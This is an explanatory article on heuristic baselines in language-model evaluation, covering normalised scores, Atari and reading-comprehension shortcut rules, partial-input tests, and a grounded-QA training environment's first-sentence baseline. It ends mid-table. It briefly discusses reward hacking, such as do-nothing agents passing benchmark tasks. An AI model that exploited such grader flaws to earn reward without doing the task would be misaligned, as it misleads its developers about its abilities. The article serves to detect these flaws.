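# Heuristic baselines in LLM evaluation environments: why simple non-learned policies are reported alongside trained models

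## What a heuristic baseline is and how to read a score against it

A heuristic baseline is a fixed, hand-written rule, with no learned parameters, that evaluators run through a test for large language models (LLMs) in place of a model. Typical rules are "return the first sentence of the passage" and "always refuse". The rule gets the same tasks as the models and is scored by the same program. Since it cannot read, reason or plan, a model could match its score without those abilities. Researchers therefore report its score next to the models' scores. A model that scores 60% has achieved a lot if the best simple rule scores 5%, but almost nothing if that rule scores 58%.

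The practice is older than language models, but it matters more now that developers use the same programs to test and train models. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers adjust a model's parameters so that it earns more reward, and any reward a trivial rule can earn is also available to the model during training. Interviewees told Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, that resistance to "reward hacking" (earning the score without doing the task) was a key mark of quality in a training environment. Running a ten-line rule is about the easiest way to check for this resistance.

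### One question, from passage to reward

In grounded question answering, a model must answer only from a supplied passage and must decline when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Suppose a program sends a model the passage "The Harlow footbridge opened in 1931. A flood closed it in 1974, and it reopened two years later," and the question "In what year did the bridge reopen?" The program scores the answer "1976" as 1 and "1931" as 0. If the question were "Who designed the bridge?", the model would have to decline.

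The environment is the whole program that gives tasks, accepts actions (here, answers) and returns a numerical reward. The grader is the part that computes the reward from an answer, and it may be a few lines of code or a second model. An episode is one run through a task, from the first thing the model sees to the last thing it does. Anthropic calls each attempt a trial and runs several per task because a model's output varies between runs. A fixed rule needs only one trial per task unless it makes random choices.

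A policy is any rule, learned or hand-written, that maps observations to actions. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on how LLM agents explore, writes it as a probability distribution π(a | H, g) over the next action a, given the episode's history H and the goal g. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In the footbridge task the episode lasts one step, so H is the passage. For an agent that books flights, H grows with every message and database lookup. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same loop of observation, action and reward, and adds that an LLM can choose the actions or compute the reward.

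A policy does not have to be a neural network under these definitions, which is why the comparison works. An evaluator replaces the call to the model with a line of code and leaves everything else unchanged.

The word "baseline" has a second, unrelated meaning in RL, and papers on LLM training often use both. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, update a model in proportion to (R − c)∇log π, where R is the reward and c is a number that RL textbooks call the baseline, often the model's own average reward on that prompt. Subtracting c leaves the average update unchanged as long as c does not depend on the action, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions. A well-chosen c makes the individual updates less noisy. This kind of baseline changes as the model improves and is used only in training, whereas a heuristic baseline is a fixed reference reported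 with the results.

### The kinds of baseline

Each simple policy isolates a different way of earning reward without the skill.

| Policy | What it does with the footbridge question | What its score isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Returns a sentence or word drawn at random | Luck |
| Constant | Returns one fixed answer, say "1931", to every question | Answers that recur too often |
| Do-nothing | Ends the episode without answering | Payment for inaction |
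| Copying | Returns the first sentence | Overlap between passage and answer |
| Refusal | Returns "the passage does not say" | The share of unanswerable questions, and any payment for caution |
| Rule-based script | Finds "reopened" and returns the nearest year, 1974 | The reach of surface patterns |
| Untrained model | Answers as the model did before RL in this environment | What the training added |
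| Oracle | Returns "1976" from the answer key | The most the grader will pay |

The results should include the untrained model and the oracle policy, but neither is a heuristic baseline. An untrained model may already have the skill under test, such as reading, so its score can't show how well a policy does without that skill. The oracle policy's score marks the top of the scale. The useful marker for the bottom is the floor, which is the highest score reached by any policy known to lack the skill.

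The floor has to be the highest score among several trivial policies, because a random policy often scores low. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) turned Atari 2600 video games into a common test for learning programs. They ran 37 trivial players through each game: one that pressed buttons at random, 18 that held a single joystick action for the whole game, and 18 that held one action 95% of the time and otherwise pressed at random. In the submarine game Seaquest, the random player averaged 108 points and the best player that mostly held one action averaged 451, compared with 156 for a human beginner and 665 for the best learning program. That program scored about six times as high as the random player but only about one and a half times as high as the best trivial player, so a table with only the random row would have exaggerated its advantage.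 In Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, a policy that took no action scored higher than every learning program and every other trivial player, because doing nothing loses no points. The learning programs beat the trivial players in 40 of 55 games.

### The normalised score

A raw score can be set between the floor and the oracle score with one formula:

normalised score = (s − b) / (o − b)

Here s is the model's score, b is the floor and o is the oracle's score. A result of 0 means the model matched the best simple rule, and 1 means it earned the highest score the grader can give. A negative result means it did worse than that rule.

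Suppose an environment holds 100 questions like the footbridge one, and the passage gives no answer to 30 of them. The grader gives 1 for a correct answer or a correct refusal, so the refusal policy averages 0.30. If copying the first sentence averages 0.22 and picking a random sentence averages 0.12, the floor is the highest of the three, 0.30. The oracle averages 0.95 because the grader's string matching wrongly rejects five answers from its own key. A model that averages 0.75 has a normalised score of 0.45/0.65, or 0.69, which puts it about two thirds of the way from the floor to the oracle.

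The ratio of a model's score to its baseline tells the reader little, though people are more often tempted to report it. The model above, for example, scored two and a half times the baseline. With the oracle still at 0.95, two models could each score four times their baseline and perform very differently. One scores 0.80 against a baseline of 0.20, which closes 80% of the gap between baseline and oracle. The other scores 0.08 against a baseline of 0.02, which closes about 6% of the gap and leaves the model failing on nearly every task. For any fixed positive score, the ratio grows without limit as the baseline b approaches zero.

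Bellemare and colleagues had this problem when comparing scores across games with different point scales. One method they tried divided each score by the absolute value of the random player's average. In Freeway, where the player walks a chicken across a road, the random player scores almost nothing, so learning programs with ordinary scores of 10 to 20 got normalized scores in the thousands. In *Atari-5* (2022), a later paper on choosing a small subset of the games, random play averages 0.01 in Freeway and an average human scores 29.6. A program that scores 15 has 1,500 times the random score and has covered 51% of the distance from random play to the human.

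The two-ended formula comes from this same line of work. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022), another Atari paper, gives it with a "base" and a "reference" score and credits it to Bellemare and colleagues and to Mnih and colleagues (2015). In the original 2012 version, however, the scale ran from the worst of the 37 trivial players to the best, so a program had to score above 1, not 0, to beat them all.

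Subtracting the floor also works when rewards can be negative. *AgentTune* (2026), a software toolkit for training LLM agents, includes a reward for yes/no questions that gives 0.6 for a correct answer and −1.0 for a wrong one. If half the correct answers are "yes", a policy that always answers "yes" averages −0.2, and a model with 75% accuracy averages 0.2. The ratio of the two scores is −1, which is meaningless. The normalised score is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, which is sensible because 75% accuracy is halfway between the constant policy's 50% and a perfect 100%.

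A normalised score is only as useful as its two reference points. Atari games have no answer key, so researchers use a human score in place of the oracle's, and the result depends on which human they choose. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) uses the human world record, which reduces many "superhuman" results to a modest fraction of the record. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the random and average human scores are both too low to be good reference points. *Atari-5* gives them as −18.55 and −16.4, only 2.15 points apart, so a player that never touched the ball and finished on 0 would have a normalised score of 8.6, or 860% of human performance.

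### A grid-world study with language models

Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025), in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, applied the comparison to LLMs. They used MiniGrid, a set of small mazes in which an agent turns and steps until it reaches a goal square. They drew each maze in text symbols and asked a small model, either Meta's Llama 3.1 8B or Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for one action at a time. For comparison, they ran a random policy and a small neural network trained by RL on each maze. Every policy played 100 episodes of at most 100 steps.

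The random policy averaged a reward of 0.216 in an empty 5×5 grid, 0.047 in an empty 16×16 grid and 0.015 in a 9×9 grid with a dividing wall. The RL policies exceeded 0.9 in all three and reached the goal every time. The table shows Llama's results with the plainest prompt relative to the random and RL averages, using the RL policy as a substitute for an oracle. The last two columns are calculated here from the averages that Yang and colleagues report.

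| Maze | Random | Llama 3.1 8B, plain prompt | RL policy | Multiple of random | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5, empty | 0.216 | 0.748 | 0.950 | 3.5 | 0.72 |
| 16×16, empty | 0.047 | 0.728 | 0.920 | 15.5 | 0.78 |
| 9×9, with wall | 0.015 | 0.177 | 0.950 | 11.8 | 0.17 |

Llama reached the goal in 98 of 100 episodes in the small empty grid and in only 31 of 100 in the walled maze, yet its multiple of the random policy's success rate is much higher in the maze. The multiple is also sensitive to sampling error in the random policy's rate. The random policy reached the goal in the maze in 6 of 100 episodes, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 12%. Even if Llama's 31% is exact, its success rate could therefore be anywhere from 2.6 to 10 times the random rate, while its normalised success rate would vary only from 0.22 to 0.29.

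The random baseline was most useful where models scored below it. Yang and colleagues tried adding several kinds of feedback to the prompt, including "policy feedback", in which the model summarised its own strategy and received that summary with the next request. All nine Llama results with policy feedback were below random. In the 5×5 grid, Llama with every kind of feedback averaged 0.170 and reached the goal in 33% of episodes. The random policy reached it in 44%, so Llama's 33% is not evidence of partial competence. With the plain prompt and policy feedback alone, Llama never reached the goal. Three Qwen results were also exactly zero, below random, though their prompts had no policy feedback.

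Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to misleading or irrelevant information in the longer prompts. That may be right, but 100 straight failures in a room where blind wandering succeeds 44 times suggest a policy that repeats one action or returns output the program cannot use, more than they suggest poor navigation. Also running a do-nothing policy and a few that always take the same action would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

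Random play was also a weak baseline in the larger empty room. In the standard 16×16 MiniGrid room, the agent starts in one corner, facing along a wall, and the goal is in the opposite corner. A script with two instructions, "step forward" and "turn right if a wall is ahead", reaches the goal by a shortest route without a map or any information about where the goal is. Yang and colleagues did not include such a script, but it should do at least as well as the RL policy. The script's score would then be the floor, and Llama's average of 0.728 would be below it. The 0.78 in the table would no longer be valid, and calculating a new value with the formula would require a true oracle score, because the RL policy would not be above the floor.

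### What a high or a low baseline score establishes

The two-instruction script is one case of a general asymmetry. A high score from a simple rule shows that reward is available without the skill, but a low score shows only that this particular rule fails. Another rule, perhaps one just as simple, may still succeed.

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built datasets to demonstrate the point about low scores. They worked with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers had been checking such datasets with partial-input baselines, models trained on only one of the two sentences. These models are learned, so they are not heuristic baselines in the strict sense, but their scores support the same inferences.

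Feng and colleagues copied each example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with that label. A model given only the hypothesis gets three identical inputs with three different correct answers, so its accuracy cannot exceed one in three, while a model that is also given the premise can read the answer from it. Checking the premise alone would expose this, so in a second version they split the label into two code words and put one in each sentence. Neither word reveals the label by itself, so both single-sentence checks miss the cue, even though the dataset is still trivial for a model given the pair.

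A milder form of this problem appears in SNLI, a real dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. Feng and colleagues' hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on it. When they also gave the model the last noun of the premise, which is of almost no use to a human reader, the score rose to 74.6%, and the model recovered about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only check had marked as hard. They conclude that no list of checks can be complete, because anyone who could write down every shortcut in advance would already have a rule-based system that solves the task.

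A high baseline score describes the environment but doesn't show how a given model behaves in it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a shortcut model already got right and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. In one example, the original premise described a girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. They rewrote the premise so that she was riding the ox in the Sahara and left the hypothesis unchanged. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer as before, which would now be wrong.

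They tested RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on the original, flawed data. It got between 75% and 90% of the edited examples right for seven of the eight kinds of label change, and 42% for the eighth, from "neutral" to "follows". They summarize the results as "above 70%", which leaves out the eighth. So the model mostly used the context, even though it could have learned from the flawed data to ignore it. The same method applies to the footbridge environment. If copying the first sentence scores well there, an evaluator can move the answers to later sentences and see whether the model's score falls along with the copying rule's.

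### Why a rule without the skill gets paid

The structure of the reward is often part of the explanation. An additive reward is a weighted sum of components, so a policy can receive some of it for a wrong answer. *AgentTune* has a function for building such sums, and one component in its catalogue awards up to 0.1 for a well-formed sequence of tool call and response. A gated reward counts its other components only when a condition, usually correctness, is met.

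The rest of the explanation lies in the tasks and the grader. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a term for each. Task validity holds when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. Outcome validity holds when a positive result from the grader means that the agent solved the task. The footbridge environment would lack task validity if every answer appeared in the first sentence, and outcome validity if the grader accepted any reply containing a year.

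Heuristic baselines and oracles test opposite halves of these conditions. A high score from a simple rule shows that an agent can succeed without the skill, and a low score from an oracle shows that correct answers can get no credit. Zhu and colleagues recommend using an automatic oracle solver to check the task set-up. Neither score alone shows where the fault lies. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe this flaw once as a failure of task validity and once as a failure of the grader's checks.

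They also recommend that every benchmark report the score of a trivial agent. Of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined, only GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, did so. Its developers included the results of a plain search engine. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

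## Reading-comprehension datasets: answering without the question or the passage

Most of the agentic benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined had no trivial baseline, but researchers who test how well computers read had been reporting such baselines since the 1990s. In 1999 Hirschman and colleagues collected 600 comprehension questions for schoolchildren. They found that counting the words each sentence shared with the question, with a few linguistic rules added, picked the right sentence 40% of the time. Later datasets were larger and posed their questions differently, so their makers wrote new rules for them.

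### MCTest and the sliding window

Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) built *MCTest* by paying crowdworkers to write 660 short children's stories, each with four multiple-choice questions. The stories were fictional, so a program could not look the answers up elsewhere. At least two of the four questions had to draw on more than one sentence, which the researchers hoped would defeat simple word matching. For the larger set of 500 stories (MC500), software also checked that the right answer was never the only option to appear in the story.

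They then wrote a word-matching rule, the sliding window, to see how far it would get:

1. Put the words of the question and of one answer option into a set S.
2. Give each word w of the story the weight log(1 + 1/C(w)), where C(w) is the number of times w occurs in the story. Rare words weigh more.
3. Slide a window along the story one word at a time. The window is as many words long as S has members. At each stop, add up the weights of the words in the window that belong to S.
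4. Keep the highest total as the option's score, repeat for the other options, and return the option with the highest score.

In the story "First Mara painted the gate. Her brother Tom fixed the broken lamp. Then Lena swept the yard," the word "the" occurs three times and weighs log(4/3), or 0.288. Every other word occurs once and weighs log 2, or 0.693. The table gives the best window for each option on two questions.

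| Option | "Who fixed the lamp?" | Score | "Who worked before Tom fixed the lamp?" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | fixed, the, lamp | 1.67 | Tom, fixed, the, lamp | 2.37 |
| Tom | Tom, fixed, the, lamp | 2.37 | Tom, fixed, the, lamp | 2.37 |
| Lena | fixed, the, lamp | 1.67 | Tom, fixed, the, lamp, Lena | 3.06 |

The rule gets the first question right. On the second it returns Lena, but the answer is Mara. The window for that question is eight words long, so it can include the words about the lamp and Lena's name, but Mara's name is too far away. The word "before" doesn't affect the choice because it doesn't occur in the story.

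Richardson and colleagues added a second rule that favors options whose words appear near the question's words in the story. It takes the smallest distance, in words, between an option word and a question word, ignoring common words such as "the", divides it by the length of the story minus one, and subtracts the result from the window score. According to a later correction on the project's web page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, the program should instead average the smallest distances over all the question words.

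On the MC500 test questions, where chance is 25%, the window rule alone scored 51.5% and the two rules together scored 56.7%. A program built to judge whether one text implies another scored 53.5%, less than the two rules together. Combining that program with the rules gave the best system score, 60.8%. Crowdworkers scored 96.9%, after Richardson and colleagues excluded the few who scored under 80%.

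Requiring multi-sentence questions made little difference on this set. The combined rules scored 57.4% on questions that needed one sentence and 56.1% on those that needed several. On the smaller set of 160 stories, the gap was much larger (75.9% against 57.8%), but even the lower score is far above chance.

The web page also reports a version of the combined rules that treats ties differently and gives more weight to distance, which raised their score on MC500 to 59.9%. The best system it lists, from 2016, scored 71.0%. A neural network that Yin and colleagues published the same year scored 52.9%. That would look like fairly good reading if compared only with chance, but it is below the plain sliding window's 54.3%.

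Other researchers used the window to compare the difficulty of datasets. *RACE* (2017), a collection of school examination questions, reports that the window scored 37.3% on its middle-school part and 30.4% on its high-school part, against 51.5% on MCTest. It also compares datasets by the window's relative improvement over random guessing, which was 28.6% on RACE and 92.2% on one part of the Children's Book Test, a dataset with ten options per question. This comparison has the same problem as the Atari ratios. The window's accuracy was about 32% on RACE, where chance is 25%, and about 19% on the Children's Book Test part, where chance is 10%. In both cases the window covers roughly a tenth of the distance from chance to a perfect score, which suggests that the two datasets are about equally open to word matching.

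### Counting names in the news

For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues needed far more questions than crowdworkers could write. They took about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, which both print bullet-point summaries with their stories. They made each question by deleting a name from a bullet point, and the program had to fill in the blank using the article.

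A program that had seen enough Daily Mail headlines could complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" without reading the article. To prevent this, Hermann and colleagues replaced every name with an arbitrary marker, such as ent212, and reshuffled the markers each time a program loaded an example. They concluded that performance on the data "truly measures reading comprehension capability", but the results of their own simple rules give reason to doubt this.

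The maximum-frequency rule returns the marker that occurs most often in the article, without using the question. It was right 33.2% of the time on CNN and 25.5% on the Daily Mail, although an article contained about 25 different names on average. The exclusive-frequency rule returns the most frequent marker that does not appear in the question, because a bullet point seldom names the same person twice. It was right 39.3% of the time on CNN and 32.8% on the Daily Mail.

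The word-distance rule does use the question. It lays the question over the article so that the blank falls on one of the names, then measures how far each question word is from the nearest matching word in the article. *The Goldilocks Principle* (2015), which introduced the Children's Book Test, writes the penalty for the i-th question word as

P = min( min{ |i − j| : sⱼ = qᵢ }, m )

where qᵢ is the question word, sⱼ is the j-th word of the stretch of article beneath the question, and m is a cap. The rule adds up the penalties for each possible placement and returns the name with the lowest total. Hermann and colleagues chose a cap of 8 by trying values on separate validation data, so the rule has one tuned number.

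The word-distance baseline scored 50.9% on CNN and 55.5% on the Daily Mail, against 63.8% and 69.0% for the best neural networks. It also easily beat a program that parsed who did what to whom (40.2% and 35.5%), which Hermann and colleagues had expected to do better. They attribute the result to the questions being made from bullet points that reuse the article's wording. For example, one question says that Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown, and the article describes him as "good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson", so matching words is enough to identify X.

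The frequency rules also help to interpret the score of one of the networks. Hermann and colleagues trained a version of their best design that had to give every word of the article equal attention. It scored 39.4% on CNN, almost exactly what the exclusive-frequency rule scored by counting. Without the rule's score for comparison, a reader might have credited the network with some understanding of the articles.

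*Building Large Machine Reading-Comprehension Datasets using Paragraph Vectors* (2016) puts human accuracy on this data at about 75%, an estimate it takes from *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016). Some questions were ambiguous, and some had faulty answers. For example, the software that grouped names had treated "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" as two people. An oracle policy would still score 100% because it copies the answer key, including its errors. On CNN, the best network closed 26% of the gap between the word-distance rule and the oracle, and 54% of the gap between the rule and human readers.

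### SQuAD: the same rule without answer options

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer could be any stretch of words in the paragraph, so the sliding window had no options to choose from and the rule had to produce its own:

1. Split each sentence into its grammatical phrases and treat every phrase as a candidate answer.
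2. Count the words and word pairs that the question shares with the candidate's sentence, leaving out the candidate itself.
3. Keep the candidates with the highest count.
4. Choose among them with the MCTest window, applied to that one sentence.

The main measure was F1, which gives partial credit when the returned words overlap with the correct ones. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned words that are correct) and recall (the share of correct words that the answer includes). A random phrase averaged 4.3%, the window rule averaged 19.7%, and adding the distance rule raised that to 20.0%. The best model in the paper, a logistic regression over hand-designed features, averaged 51.0%, and people averaged 86.8%.

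Word matching may work on SQuAD despite the window rule's F1 of 20%, and the floor is probably well above that score. The logistic regression chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so most of its difficulty was in choosing the exact phrase. The window rule can fail in the same way, and its F1 does not separate a wrong sentence from a wrong phrase. Better use of surface features also raised the score. When Rajpurkar and colleagues removed the regression's two most useful groups of features, which linked particular words and grammatical paths to answers, it still averaged 35.8% on the development set. The remaining features were mostly word-match counts, phrase lengths and grammatical labels.

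Rajpurkar and colleagues had tried to prevent word matching in SQuAD by asking crowdworkers to use their own words and disabling copy and paste. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) reports that the crowdworkers often borrowed from the paragraph anyway. It also cites a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to SQuAD passages. The sentence should not have changed the answer, but it easily fooled systems trained on SQuAD.

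### The first paragraph of a Wikipedia page

Kwiatkowski and colleagues avoided borrowed wording by using real Google queries, whose writers had not seen the page. A program receives a query and a whole Wikipedia page. It must return the part that answers the query, usually a paragraph, or report that the page has no answer. (SQuAD 2.0 had also added unanswerable questions, which made always abstaining a baseline worth running.)

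The simplest rule returns the first paragraph of every page, since Wikipedia articles tend to open with a summary. On the development set it had a precision of 22.2%, a recall of 37.8% and an F1 of 27.8%. The best model at publication reached an F1 of 54.8%, a single human annotator 73.4%, and a vote among 20 annotators 87.2%. HallucinationGuard-Env, a 2026 environment, has a similar baseline that returns the first sentence.

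A second rule did better without looking at the page's text. It finds the training question that shares the most words with the new one, giving rare words more weight, and copies that question's annotated answer. This can work because 79% of the development pages also appear in the training set. Its F1 of 32.4% is the floor for comparison. *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions* (Alberti, Lee and Collins, 2019) reports a model that closed 30% of the gap between the best earlier model and the 20-annotator vote, which puts it at about 64.5%.

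F1 can also be high for a policy that never declines to answer. The first-paragraph rule always answers, so its precision is its number of correct answers divided by all questions, and its recall is the same number divided by the answerable questions. Dividing its precision (22.2) by its recall (37.8) therefore gives the share of questions that count as answerable, about 59%. A policy that always answered and found the right paragraph whenever there was one would have 59% precision and 100% recall. Its F1 would be 74%, about the same as the single annotator's.

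The next table compares the rules' scores with those of models and people from the same period. The last column gives the normalised score, using human performance in place of an oracle's.

| Dataset and measure | Fixed rule | Rule's score | Best model at publication | People | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest (MC500), accuracy | Window and distance | 56.7 | 60.8 | 96.9 | 0.10 |
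| CNN, accuracy | Word distance | 50.9 | 63.8 | about 75 | 0.54 |
| Daily Mail, accuracy | Word distance | 55.5 | 69.0 | about 75 | 0.69 |
| SQuAD, F1 | Window and distance | 20.0 | 51.0 | 86.8 | 0.46 |
| Natural Questions, F1 | First paragraph | 27.8 | 54.8 | 87.2 | 0.45 |

The MCTest model has a higher raw score than the SQuAD model, but it barely improves on word matching. The SQuAD model's improvement over its rule-based baseline would be smaller if that baseline were stronger.

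### Training a model on half the input

The maximum-frequency rule, which ignores the question, and the closest-question rule, which ignores the page, both depend on someone having guessed that a particular cue would work. A partial-input test doesn't require such a guess. The researcher trains and scores a model with one part of every example removed, and any accuracy above chance comes from what is left.

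Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained question-only and passage-only models on five datasets. The passage-only models exceeded 50% accuracy on 14 of the 20 artificial reasoning tasks in bAbI, one of these datasets, and sometimes matched the model that also had the question. The matches are stronger evidence than the 50% figure, because some bAbI tasks have yes-or-no answers and guessing would score 50% on those. Each question in the Children's Book Test comes with 20 sentences of story, but a model needed only the last one to reach comparable accuracy.

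Kaushik and Lipton found SQuAD and CNN better constructed. The CNN finding is compatible with a word-distance rule getting half the questions right, because the rule compares the question with the article, and a model given only one of them can't do that.

The same year, Gururangan and colleagues applied the test to natural language inference in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses without the premises. It could perform well even though, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out, the task is ill-defined when the model has only one of the two sentences.

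The cues came from the habits of the crowdworkers, who had to write three hypotheses for each premise. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis, that at least three people are on the dock, leaves out the details. The neutral one adds a motive, that she is helping to provide for her family. The contradiction inserts the word "not".

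Poliak and colleagues ran hypothesis-only models on ten natural language inference datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), these models beat a policy that always returns the most common label on six of the ten. Poliak and colleagues' own paper, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), accepts that some of this success may be legitimate. A model may reject a hypothesis because it is false of the world, and knowledge of the world is arguably part of understanding language. That reasoning would not justify similar success in grounded question answering, where the answer has to come from the passage.

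A learned partial-input model may be very capable but lacks information it should need, whereas a fixed rule usually has the whole input but is too simple to interpret it. The learned model can find cues that nobody has thought of, but it needs training examples, and its score depends on how well it was trained. The score also doesn't identify the cue, a point that *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in inference datasets, makes about partial-input scores in general. With a fixed rule, the cue is known because it is written into the rule.

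An evaluator can run this test on a current language model without training it, by leaving the passage out of the prompt. The result is then harder to explain, because the model may have learned the answer from its training data rather than inferred it from a cue in the question. MCTest's fictional stories and CNN's shuffled markers were meant to keep models from relying on such outside knowledge. The distinction matters less to an environment's designer, because a model that can answer without the passage is being rewarded for something other than reading it.

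### What a failed test leaves open

Feng and colleagues' objection that a partial-input model can score at chance on a dataset full of shortcuts can be stated more generally. For a part x of the input and possible labels y, the best possible accuracy from x alone is the average of max P(y | x) over the examples. A trained model's accuracy estimates a lower bound on this best possible accuracy. In their dataset with the label split into two code words, the best possible accuracy is chance from either sentence alone and 100% from the pair.

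If a well-trained question-only model scores at chance, the questions probably contain no cue that this type of model can learn. The dataset may still contain cues in another part of the input, cues in a combination of parts, or cues that only a stronger model could find.

Fixed rules can cover some of the combinations. The sliding window and word-distance rules, for example, both measure word overlap between question and passage. SQuAD shows why such rules aren't enough either. It did comparatively well in Kaushik and Lipton's tests, and the sliding window scored only 20% on it, but Jia and Liang's distracting sentences still led systems trained on it to give wrong answers.

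The other way to answer the objection is to change the cue or the correct answer and see how the model responds. Jia and Liang tested models directly in this way, as Srikanth and Rudinger later did by rewriting premises. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this approach to models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong. It edits the record of a run to move one cue while leaving the error in place. If the judge's answer changes, the cue caused the change. The paper also measures accuracy after the edit, to detect judges that depend on a cue but don't follow it to its new position.

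*Auditing Failure Attribution* also compares a model with a simple predictor item by item. An item counts as a gain if the model gets it right and the predictor gets it wrong, and as a loss if the reverse is true. The model's accuracy minus the predictor's equals the rate of gains minus the rate of losses.

Suppose a rule answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and two models each answer 60. The first model answers all 50 of the rule's questions correctly, plus 10 others. The second misses 25 of the rule's questions but answers 35 others correctly. On the questions the rule gets wrong, the first model is therefore right 20% of the time and the second 70%, so the second shows much more of the skill being tested. Scoring only those harder questions, as some earlier work did, would hide the 25 that the second model missed. Those misses matter in a training environment because the model could earn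 more reward by adopting the rule's shortcut on those questions.

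## HallucinationGuard-Env: a policy that returns the first sentence

A developer publishing as SamSankar built *HallucinationGuard-Env*, a training environment for grounded question answering, for a hackathon in 2026. While the developer was researching the event, an AI model generated a claim that winners of an earlier round could skip straight to the final, along with an invented quotation to support it. The environment is meant to train models not to do this.

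HallucinationGuard-Env runs on OpenEnv, an open-source framework for RL environments. According to Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a page of the framework's documentation, each OpenEnv environment had its own reward logic until the framework added shared building blocks. HallucinationGuard-Env has its own grader. The developer published the code of a heuristic baseline, its score on five runs and a formula for the reward, so a reader can work out by hand what reward the baseline should get. All the scores are self-reported.

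### Three tasks and nine reward components

The environment uses 38 public datasets with about 1.09 million examples, which the developer sorted into three tasks. The last column gives the developer's estimate for frontier models. The published results don't include any frontier models.

| Task | Main datasets | Difficulty multiplier | Expected frontier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Factual grounding | SQuAD, BoolQ, ARC, OpenBookQA | 0.9 | 0.70–0.85 |
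| 2. Multi-hop synthesis (combining several sentences) | HotpotQA, CoQA, NQ-Open, MS MARCO | 1.0 | 0.55–0.70 |
| 3. Adversarial resistance (misleading or unanswerable questions) | HaluEval, TruthfulQA, FEVER, AdversarialQA | 1.1 | 0.40–0.60 |

At each step, a policy receives a question and a passage. It must return an answer and can add a supporting quotation and a confidence between 0 and 1. The grader then scores nine components.

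| Component | Weight | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 0.30 | Match with the reference answer |
| Source grounding | 0.20 | Whether the passage supports the answer |
| Citation accuracy | 0.15 | Whether the quotation occurs word for word in the passage |
| Confidence calibration | 0.15 | Whether the stated confidence fits the answer's correctness |
| Semantic consistency | 0.10 | Entailment, as judged by a language-inference model |
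| Hallucination penalty | 0.10 | Signs of invented content |
| ROUGE | 0.05 | Word overlap with the reference answer |
| BERTScore | 0.05 | Similarity of meaning to the reference answer |
| AlignScore | 0.05 | Faithfulness to the passage, as judged by a trained model |

The published formula is

reward = clamp(m · Σ wᵢsᵢ + bonus, 0, 1)

where wᵢ is a component's weight, sᵢ its score, m the difficulty multiplier, and the bonus rewards consistency. "Clamp" cuts off anything below 0 or above 1.

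The reward is additive, and factual correctness makes up only about a quarter of it. The weights sum to 1.15 rather than 1, so a policy can lose some marks and still reach the cap. On task 3, a weighted sum of 0.91 is enough for full reward.

### The baseline, line by line

The changelog describes a built-in heuristic baseline as an OpenEnv requirement. The function takes a question and a passage and never uses the question. It has four steps:

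1. Cut the passage at every full stop, trim the spaces, and discard pieces of ten characters or fewer.
2. Return the first remaining piece as the answer, or the first 120 characters of the passage if no piece remains.
3. State a confidence of 0.6.
4. Return the first 80 characters of the passage as the quotation.

For the footbridge passage, the policy returns the answer "The Harlow footbridge opened in 1931" whether the question asks about the reopening or the designer. The quotation continues into the second sentence and happens to stop after "reopened".

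Cutting at every full stop doesn't always produce a sentence. If a passage begins "Profits rose 3.5 per cent", the policy returns "Profits rose 3". As the developer notes, the quotation is often irrelevant to the question, but it is always genuine because the policy copies it from the passage.

Returning the first sentence is a copying policy, like the first-paragraph rule for Natural Questions. The developer calls it a performance floor and expects any real language model to beat it by reading the question.

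### Error bars on the baseline's score

The developer ran the rule with five random seeds, which determine the questions drawn. Each run produced 45 answers, from three episodes of five steps on each task.

| Seed | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.037 | 0.088 |
| 43 | 0.194 | 0.105 | 0.125 | 0.141 |
| 44 | 0.181 | 0.074 | 0.112 | 0.122 |
| 45 | 0.221 | 0.062 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
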